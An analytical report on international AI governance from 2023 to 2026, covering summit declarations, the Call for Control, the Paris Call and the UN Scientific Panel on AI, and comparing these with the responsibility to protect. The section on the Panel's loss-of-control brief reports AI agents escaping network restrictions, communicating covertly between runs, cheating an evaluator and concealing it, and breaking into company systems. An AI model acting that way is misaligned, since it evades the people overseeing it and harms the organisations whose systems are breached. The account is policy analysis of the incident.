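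China signed the Paris statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Published totals differ, partly because some include international organisations. On 12 February, the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) listed 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reported 61 countries, and Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* counted 62 signatories.

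India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which consisted of voluntary initiatives. By then the hosts had changed the name of the series from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the French president used his keynote to discuss cooperation with India and praise the digital payment system that lets a Mumbai street vendor take instant payments.

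The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the declarations included less about catastrophic risk. The softer wording may have helped attract signatories, but the later hosts also invited many more countries. The Wikipedia article *AI Action Summit* puts attendance at Bletchley at only 29 governments.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Stubb and Støre again raised the risks of frontier models. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that they were responding to concerns from people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text also mentions AI systems that had recently escaped testing safeguards and broken into real systems, which press reports linked to an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

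The Call makes three requests, each of a different group:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in every region.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

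The Call prohibits nothing. It mentions thresholds but does not specify which capabilities they would cover, who would measure them or what the states would do after meeting. Governments would still have to negotiate all of this (Hindustan Times, 2026). The Call also asks companies for "mandatory" testing without specifying who would make it compulsory.

The organisers decided not to ask for a slowdown or pause in AI development, as InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports from an interview with Politico. In the same interview, which DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* also relays, Stubb said he would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN. But he left the body's form open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it came under the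 UN.

Some news reports described the text as stronger than it is. The Swiss site cash.ch reported that the proposed institution would set binding standards, and Hindustan Times placed it within the UN framework, but neither detail is in the text.

Twenty states had signed as of 21 September 2026, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), and the Canadian Press report by Karadeglija (2026), *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Several outlets reported 22 countries, but the 22 names on the launch list include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Poland had not signed at the launch, and Trump told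 the General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Seven weeks later Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, and on 9 November 2026 some of them signed a second text. This time companies signed alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Hugging Face, the target of the attack that helped prompt the September appeal, also signed.

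The Paris Call's promises are more detailed than those in the September text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest summary. Developers promise to disclose the known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Together the signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and strengthen early warning of serious incidents.

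The Paris text's promise on interruption resembles an example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a ban on systems that nobody can shut down immediately. But the Paris text asks developers to provide a shutdown mechanism without forbidding them to release a system that lacks one. It also sets no common threshold for any risk.

The declaration's strictest language commits signatories to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A developer in a country with weak standards could therefore comply strictly and change very little. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. It also found no timetable or sanctions in the French communiqué.

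The two official English versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification. The Élysée's version lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as the areas needing urgent results, while the Canadian version, published the same day, omits verification. The difference has little practical effect, since the word appears only in a list of priorities, but verification is one of the things a binding agreement would most need.

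Macron announced "commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, but none of their countries is on the list of 9 November. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* conflicts with that list by naming Japan among the initial endorsers. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, noted that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. Google and Meta had both made the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

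By 23 November, Macron was claiming that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

### The Bridgetown appeal

Macron gave those numbers in a video message to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted together. At the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a common framework for managing AI risks. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him asking states in his speech to develop the framework "within the next year" and back it with "independent and credible oversight". Later that day, he told reporters that the call was for states to "begin discussions", which governments could satisfy by holding a single meeting.

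Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to implement these. The list contains no prohibition or threshold. Guterres repeated his support for banning autonomous weapons, but as a separate demand.

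The summit's organisers wanted principles and methods that each country could adapt, not a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres likewise said he was not assuming a one-size-fits-all model, and that he proposed a fund to help countries build their own capacity. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

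Guterres made the appeal himself, so support for it cannot be measured in signatures. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, eleven months before the deadline he set. He has said he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI.

| Text | What it asks, and of whom | Prohibition or threshold | Signatures, with date | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | States: apply ethical principles to AI | Rejects social scoring and mass surveillance | All 193 members (Nov 2021) | United States, then not a member |
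| Bletchley Declaration | States: study frontier risks together | None | 28 states and the EU (Nov 2023) | Most states, which were not invited |
| Seoul ministerial statement | States: propose risk thresholds | Thresholds planned, none set | 27 states and the EU (May 2024) | China |
| Seoul company commitments | Companies: stop if risk stays too high | Each company sets its own threshold | 16 companies (May 2024) | Most Chinese developers |
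| Paris statement | States: cooperate on inclusive, sustainable AI | None | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission (12 Feb 2025) | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi declaration | States: join voluntary initiatives | None | More than 80 states (Feb 2026) | No leading AI power |
| Call for Control | Companies: test models. Governments: share standards and incident reports. UN members: explore an institution | Thresholds mentioned, none defined | 20 states and the European Commission (21 Sept 2026) | United States, China, United Kingdom, France |
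| Paris Call | Companies: disclose risks and allow evaluation. Governments: protect whistleblowers and clarify liability | None | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups (9 Nov 2026); 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by Macron's count (23 Nov 2026) | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| Bridgetown appeal | UN members: develop a risk framework within a year | None | Not a signed text (23 Nov 2026) | Not applicable |

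### How much support the signatures represent

The two signed texts of late 2026 drew on largely the same governments. Of the six states that signed the Paris Call on 9 November, all but France had already signed the Call for Control. The two launch lists together name 21 states, about 11% of the UN's membership. If the 12 national leaders whom Macron later added all came from states new to both texts, the total would be 33, or 17%. That is about half of the one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively associated with a tipping point.

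Nearly three times as many states signed the Paris statement of 2025 as signed the Call for Control. Sixteen of the Call's 20 state signatories had also signed the Paris statement, so 42 signatories of that earlier, vaguer statement were missing from the Call at its launch, including China, India, Brazil and Japan. Some may have objected to the idea of an oversight institution, while others may not have been invited or may have needed more time. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI before, so their absence from the Call two months later is weak evidence that they opposed it.

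For frontier AI, the companies' signatures may matter more than those of several additional states. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models, and both signed the Paris Call although the US government did not. They can start sharing test results and incident reports without waiting for the government to act, but because the promise is voluntary, they can also stop when sharing becomes expensive.

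### Do declarations delay enforceable rules?

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, responded to the Call for Control by saying a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on regardless. As cash.ch reports, he instead wants the EU and the US government to hold developers liable now, by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer attacks. He expects that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible conduct.

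Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Deccan Herald's opinion piece on the 2025 summit, *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, compared voluntary pledges to the early history of car safety, when thousands died before seatbelts became compulsory.

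Governments also risk treating promises as a substitute for law. In September 2026, Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. A company that has signed several such agreements can tell legislators that it has already accepted its responsibilities.

The organisers reply that they are building the coalition that stricter rules will need. Stubb said he wanted to create momentum and eventually bring in the United States and China. Later texts have drawn on earlier ones. The Paris Call cites both the Seoul company commitments and the Call for Control. Guterres has backed the Call's idea of an institution that could enable verification. Støre had hoped Britain would take up the issue during its 2027 G20 presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham now plans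 to do so.

The record before 2026 is less encouraging. At Seoul, ministers promised proposals on risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the summit's statement contained none. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, called that summit a setback for managing AI risk. In November 2026, two and a half years after Seoul, the signatories of the Paris Call again promised to establish a common framework for evaluating models. A second RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, had suggested that talks focused on security risks might be more practical than broad summits. The texts of late 2026 have that narrower focus, but it is too early to tell whether it will produce rules.

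A declaration can only delay a rule that governments could otherwise have adopted. It is hard to argue that they could have adopted a global treaty, given the open opposition of the United States. The criticism is much stronger for domestic law, which signatories could pass or enforce on their own. But a government can sign a declaration and still legislate. Canada signed both texts and has introduced a bill that would impose a duty to act responsibly on companies behind AI chatbots, though the bill deals with harmful content and users in crisis rather than limits on frontier capabilities.

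Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a similar argument about conditions of sale when an interviewer asked whether her government should have an "off switch" for AI models in an emergency. Such conditions would make voluntary principles enforceable without a treaty, and they would reach companies whose own governments refuse to sign. Barbados could not do much with them alone, since a developer could leave so small a market. The European Union could do more, but its regulators would first have to turn the Paris Call's general promises into requirements they could check.

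## What expert panels contribute and where their influence stops

The governments that signed the Call for Control want an institution that could bring them together when AI models cross capability thresholds. Someone would first have to define those capabilities and judge whether a model has them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. Governments often appoint a panel of experts when they need to act on something they do not understand.

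### Three kinds of panel

A scientific assessment body reviews existing research and reports what is known and how certain it is. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. The IPCC describes the likely effects of different policies but may not tell governments which to adopt.

A high-level panel consists of eminent people, such as former ministers, executives and professors. A Secretary-General or a government usually appoints them for a limited time to make recommendations, and the members approve their own text. The commission that devised the responsibility to protect was one such panel.

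In a group of governmental experts, selected governments each name an expert, often a diplomat, who in practice speaks for that government. The group can recommend rules but normally needs every member's agreement to do so. In 2015 experts from 20 states agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by their report. A successor group failed to agree on a report in 2017. The group that discusses autonomous weapons has a similar name but is open to every party to the treaty under which it meets.

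| Panel | Kind | Who chooses the members | Who approves the text | May it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientific assessment | Governments nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists selects them | Governments approve the summary line by line | No |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Scientific assessment | The Secretary-General proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints | The members | No |
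| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Eminent people | The Secretary-General | The members | Yes |
| UN cyber group of 2015 | Government experts | Selected governments | The experts, by consensus | Yes |

### How experts influence states

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of expert influence in a 1992 article on what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise on a problem that concerns policymakers. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim.

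In Haas's account, experts have the most influence when governments are uncertain. Officials who do not understand a problem may not know what their country's interests are, so they ask specialists. If the specialists agree, they can change what a government thinks it wants. Their influence lasts longer if some of them get jobs inside ministries.

Haas's main example was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean in the 1970s. Algeria's government at first suspected that pollution controls would hold back its industry. Haas found that Algeria and Egypt came to support stronger measures after marine scientists and ecologists gained influence in their administrations. Renata Dwan heard a similar suspicion from developing countries about "AI safety". If Haas is right, those governments are more likely to be persuaded by their own experts than by a report from New York. The direction of causation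 is uncertain, however, because a government that has already changed its mind may promote the scientists who agree with it.

Expert panels can help a norm by settling facts, so that states argue about what to do instead of whether a danger exists. They can also supply wording, as the 2015 cyber group did, and diplomats often accept a phrase from a panel more easily than one from a rival government. A panel with members from many regions can make a proposal look less like the project of a few rich countries. A report that governments requested also gives them an occasion to discuss a subject they might otherwise postpone.

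### The price of government approval

The IPCC gives governments unusual control over a scientific text. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. But delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on each sentence. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that contradict their chapters, so in practice governments can delete a true statement much more easily than they can insert a false one.

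Government delegates sometimes delete much of what an expert panel writes. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the IPCC's chapter on international cooperation, complained in a 2014 open letter that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He wrote that they had cut whatever made any government uncomfortable.

Once governments have approved an expert panel's findings, they find it harder to disown them, though not impossible. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

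The 1.5°C report also shows how scientists can inform a threshold without recommending one. Governments chose in 2010 to limit warming to 2°C, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 they added the aim of staying within 1.5°C. They then asked the IPCC to study the lower figure. The IPCC reported that coral reefs would decline by 70–90% at 1.5°C and that more than 99% would be lost at 2°C, and it left governments to decide how much that difference mattered.

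An AI panel could do the same for a capability threshold if there were an agreed way to measure the capability. Temperature has a standard scale, but no comparable scale exists for a model's ability to replicate itself or deceive its testers.

### How the UN Scientific Panel came about

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Scientific Panel describes the Advisory Body as a temporary group set up to advise on policy. Its final report of September 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Advisory Body did not recommend an international AI agency, but it wrote that states might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

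World leaders accepted both proposals the same month in the Global Digital Compact. They were easy to accept because neither body would have power over a state. Diplomats then spent eleven months negotiating the details. A June 2025 draft limited the experts to "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports. The phrase remained in the final text, resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

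The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates a panel of 40 people who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel produces one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed.

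States wanted different things from the Panel. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, stressed sovereignty and help building capacity, while the European Union stressed scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The 117 states in favor make up about 61% of the UN's membership, because 72 states did not vote. Ukraine supported the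 Panel itself but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The members include two Americans and two Chinese. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

Governments do not approve any of the Panel's text, although the Panel is often compared with the IPCC. At a briefing on 1 July 2026, Bengio told reporters that people who had seen the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart, according to a United Nations transcript. Diplomats therefore cannot delete the Panel's findings. But no government has agreed to those findings either, so a minister who dislikes one can ignore it without contradicting anything the government has approved.

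### The preliminary report

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. They warned that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk could lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions.

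Scientists can weaken a text even when no diplomats are involved. Ressa described the findings as the "floor of our concern", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on them and the most contested claims needed the most negotiation. The agreement was broad but not unanimous, and no member had to endorse every point. The report therefore probably understates the concerns of its most worried members, though it may overstate those of its least worried.

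The Panel observed that leading developers had begun to restrict the release of models that exceeded risk thresholds the companies had set themselves. There is no standard evaluation or outside verification for these thresholds. A government could use this finding to argue for common thresholds, but the Panel did not suggest what they should be.

The executive summary does not propose any prohibitions. The Panel wrote in its governance chapter that a balanced approach would combine binding law with softer instruments such as ethical codes, technical standards and voluntary commitments, but it did not say which dangers would need binding law.

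Informing and advising are hard to separate, and the Panel sometimes did both. It called a UN-based platform for dialogue with developers "one promising option". In its chapter on human rights and democracy, it favoured regulating the systems that persuade and manipulate people, rather than only the content they produce. Ressa told reporters this was the report's strongest directional claim. That preference would matter for any red line against mass manipulation, because banning certain content would restrict different companies than banning certain systems.

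The Panel found that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk was poorly understood. This uncertainty weakens the factual case for a specific threshold on biological weapons, though a government could reasonably want one before the evidence is complete. The Panel also found little evidence on whether existing governance instruments work in practice. It counted more than 40 types, most of which companies apply to themselves.

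An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving out recommendations made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", and that states would do the prescribing in Geneva the following week.

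The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, and the resolution asks its co-chairs only for a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 session are also to hold consultations on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. None of these steps requires governments to respond to a particular finding, let alone negotiate a prohibition.

### What the Panel may not study

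Resolution 79/325 limits the Panel to non-military AI. Two of the ten examples in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, on nuclear command and autonomous weapons, are therefore outside the Panel's remit. The Panel has also excluded military misuse of chemical and biological technologies, though it can study misuse by terrorists and other private groups.

Excluding military uses from the Panel's work is awkward because the same model may have both military and civilian uses. If a developer found that its model could break into well-defended computer networks, the Panel could assess what criminals might do with it but not what an army might do. Governments would then have an incomplete picture of why some of them might refuse to give up the capability.

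Campaigners would like the Panel to do more within the civilian field. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), published two days after the preliminary report, asks it to prioritise evidence on high-risk capabilities and uses that could inform discussions of red lines. The mandate seems to allow this. For example, the Panel could compare tests for autonomous replication and report how often each is wrong, while leaving governments to choose an acceptable error rate.

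### The brief on loss of control

The first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face, came out on 21 September 2026, the same day as the Call for Control. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator and attempted to cover this up, and they broke into some of the computer systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents took each step without a person directing it, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

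The Panel used the case to explain why greater ability may not make AI systems safer. Making a system more capable can help if it fails because it lacks knowledge, but if it is pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, better planning may make it more effective at pursuing that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the passage in full. The Panel's explanation gives those drafting a red line a reason to test for dangerous goals as well as dangerous abilities.

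The brief also defines loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Participants in the Athens Roundtable had agreed that loss of control should be forbidden without agreeing on what it was, so a definition from a UN body could save negotiators some time. They would still have to decide what "reliably" means, since governments might disagree about whether a system that obeys a shutdown command 999 times in 1,000 meets that standard.

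The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also set no capability threshold, so the UN's own scientists had not yet said where any of the thresholds mentioned in the Call for Control might lie. The Panel described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems, for instance by reporting incidents and layering safeguards, but it did not recommend any measures.

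Some press reports did not keep findings separate from recommendations. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology. The Panel does not speak for the UN, and its summary of the brief contains no such demand. The Panel's press office had made the mistake easier by quoting Panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

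The brief succeeded in getting attention. Leaders were arriving for the General Assembly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the Security Council later that week. Guterres publicly supported the brief the same day. It is much less clear that the brief changed any government's position, since the leaders who signed the Call for Control had settled that text before the brief appeared.

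### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific assessment before the UN had a scientific panel. Its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. An advisory panel included one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The contributing experts had full discretion over the content, so the governments represented on the panel could comment on the text but could not remove anything from it.

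The Safety Report covers only the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, while the UN Panel also has to deal with matters such as education, languages and economic development. Like the UN Panel, the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes.

Bengio chairs both the UN Panel and the Safety Report. The UN Panel also cites the Safety Report for some of its main claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, so governments should not treat agreement between the two as two independent findings. The UN Panel's main addition is political. The General Assembly appointed its members, who come from 37 countries, and this makes it harder for a government outside the Bletchley group to dismiss the findings as somebody else's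 science.

### The charge of overreach

When the Assembly voted on the Panel's members, the American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

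This objection is legally weak. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss and make recommendations on a very wide range of subjects, and the Panel has no power to make recommendations, set rules, inspect a company or demand a document. The United States had also let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote six months earlier, under the same president.

The political objection is more serious. When experts define a danger, they influence which remedies seem reasonable, and some of the Panel's supporters want its work to lead to rules. At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres urged governments not to wait and warned of what would happen if AI advanced "without shared rules". An American official who opposes such rules has reason to see the Panel as a first step towards them.

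The United States voted against the Panel even though the Panel's mandate already ruled out recommendations. According to the Panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If the US government ignores the evidence, the Panel can still inform every other country, but those countries have little control over how frontier models are built.

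### Evidence that arrives too late

The Panel itself says its work may come too late because of an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time the evidence is clear, they may have missed the chance to act. The figures in the July report ran only to May, which Ressa said already felt "like a while ago".

The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027, ten months after the first. According to a study the Panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would increase by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 between the two reports. By then, the Global Call's end-of-2026 deadline for an international agreement will also have passed.

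The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) anticipated this and suggested that each of the Panel's working groups report every six months. The thematic briefs are a partial substitute for such reports. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which is fast for a committee of 40.

Publishing faster would solve only part of the problem, because the Panel depends on what others disclose. For the September brief, it relied on the two companies' own accounts, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and wider research. It might have had nothing to write about if OpenAI had disclosed nothing. Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel no right of access to unreleased models or companies' incident records.

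Governments could also depend less on timely evidence by putting the burden of proof on developers, as the Beijing scientists proposed. A regulator could then refuse a release without waiting for a UN panel to establish that the system was dangerous. The Panel's finding that reliable methods of control are lacking would support such a rule.

### Co-chairs who had taken a side

Both co-chairs had publicly supported international red lines before they took office. Ressa launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly in 2025. Bengio endorsed it, and its website quotes him calling red lines "a crucial step towards preventing unacceptable AI risks". A government that opposes red lines could fairly ask whether they should lead a body that is supposed to have no view on the subject.

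The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. It does not bar people who have argued for a policy, and could hardly do so without losing many of the field's best-known researchers. The co-chairs' views were public when the other members elected them. Bengio told reporters that he and Ressa remained active in policy debates outside the Panel, and compared this to what climate scientists do.

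According to Haas, a common policy aim helps hold an epistemic community together and make it effective. Bengio wants a firmer separation between facts and preferences, because he believes that mixing them distorts the facts. A panel that separates them may have to give up some influence, since the people with the strongest views are often the ones who persuade governments.

The July report is some evidence that the co-chairs did not impose their views. Its executive summary would have been the obvious place to promote the Global Call, and it does not do so. The choice of topics is harder to judge. The Panel chooses the subjects of its thematic briefs, and it began with loss of control, which has long worried Bengio. The Hugging Face attack was an obvious reason to start there, but members had also discussed a brief on children.

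In February, the United Kingdom's representative urged the Panel's members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it, which would be a useful safeguard. If the Panel also recorded the main disagreements behind each finding, readers could see where the co-chairs' views had prevailed.

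## The responsibility to protect, from expert commission to unanimous endorsement

The UN's scientific panel on AI is not allowed to recommend rules, but some earlier panels were. One of them, a commission of twelve, proposed the responsibility to protect in December 2001. Under this norm, each state must protect its population from mass atrocities, and other states may act together when it manifestly fails to do so. The subject was far more contested than AI, but world leaders endorsed a version of the norm on behalf of every UN member in September 2005.

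The leaders' version is in two paragraphs of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005). In paragraph 138, each state accepts a responsibility to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Paragraph 139 gives the international community a responsibility to help through diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. If those are inadequate and a government "manifestly" fails to protect its people, states are "prepared to take collective action", which can include military force, through the Security Council, case by case.

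### The commission's proposal

Two failures and one disputed success in the 1990s had made the subject urgent. The Security Council did not stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, although UN troops were in the country. A year later UN forces failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, a Bosnian town the UN had declared a safe area. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to protect the people of Kosovo, without the Council's approval. Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked governments how they would respond to another Rwanda if they considered intervention an unacceptable assault on sovereignty.

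Canada and several foundations responded by setting up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which published *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001). Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat, chaired it. The other members included an American, a Russian and an Indian. Nobody from China was a member, but the Commission held one of its twelve consultations in Beijing. The members agreed on the report unanimously. The co-chairs wrote that it did not fully reflect any one member's preferences, but that all members thought it was politically achievable.

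The Commission began with what a state owes its own people, whereas earlier arguments had been about whether outsiders had a right to intervene. It argued that a state's sovereignty includes a responsibility to protect its people, and that if the state is "unwilling or unable" to do so, the responsibility passes to other states, which should try to prevent atrocities, react to those that happen and help to rebuild afterwards.

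The Commission set strict conditions for military action. Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing had to be under way or imminent. Intervening states had to act mainly to stop the suffering, exhaust other options first, use no more force than necessary, and have a reasonable chance of success.

The Commission also proposed ways to respond to a deadlocked Security Council. It said the five permanent members should agree not to veto an intervention to protect people if most of the Council supported it, unless their own vital interests were involved. If the Council still failed to act, the General Assembly could consider the matter in an emergency session, or a regional organisation could intervene and seek the Council's approval afterwards. The Commission warned that if the Council did nothing in a shocking case, some states might act without it.

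### Two more reports before the Summit

The Commission had nearly finished its work when terrorists attacked New York and Washington in September 2001. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 damaged its proposal more, because some defenders of the invasion said it would save Iraqis from their government. According to *International Responsibility as Solidarity* (2015), many governments, particularly in the global South, came to fear that talk of responsible sovereignty would become an excuse for regime change.

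Annan's High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change revived the idea in December 2004. Evans sat on the sixteen-member panel with a former Chinese foreign minister, a former Russian prime minister and a former American national security adviser. The panel endorsed the responsibility to protect as an "emerging norm", proposed five criteria for the use of force and asked the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of genocide and large-scale human rights abuses. All five permanent members had a national on the panel, but their governments later rejected the request on the veto.

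Annan took up the norm in his March 2005 report, *In Larger Freedom*. He put it in the chapter on human dignity and left the criteria in the chapter on peace and security, which made it easier for states to accept one without the other. By then the Commission's alternatives to the Security Council had been dropped. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* notes that neither of the two reports before the Summit claimed any basis for using force other than the Council's authorisation.

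| Text | When other states may act | What they owe | Criteria for force | Use of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, December 2001 | State is "unwilling or unable" to stop serious harm | An international responsibility to protect | Just-cause threshold and four precautionary principles | Restraint unless vital interests are involved |
| High-level Panel, December 2004 | Government is "powerless or unwilling" to prevent atrocities | A collective responsibility, exercised through the Council | Five criteria | Restraint in cases of genocide and large-scale abuses |
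| Secretary-General, March 2005 | State is "unable or unwilling" to protect its citizens | A responsibility to use peaceful methods; the Council may decide on force | Council should adopt criteria | No proposal |
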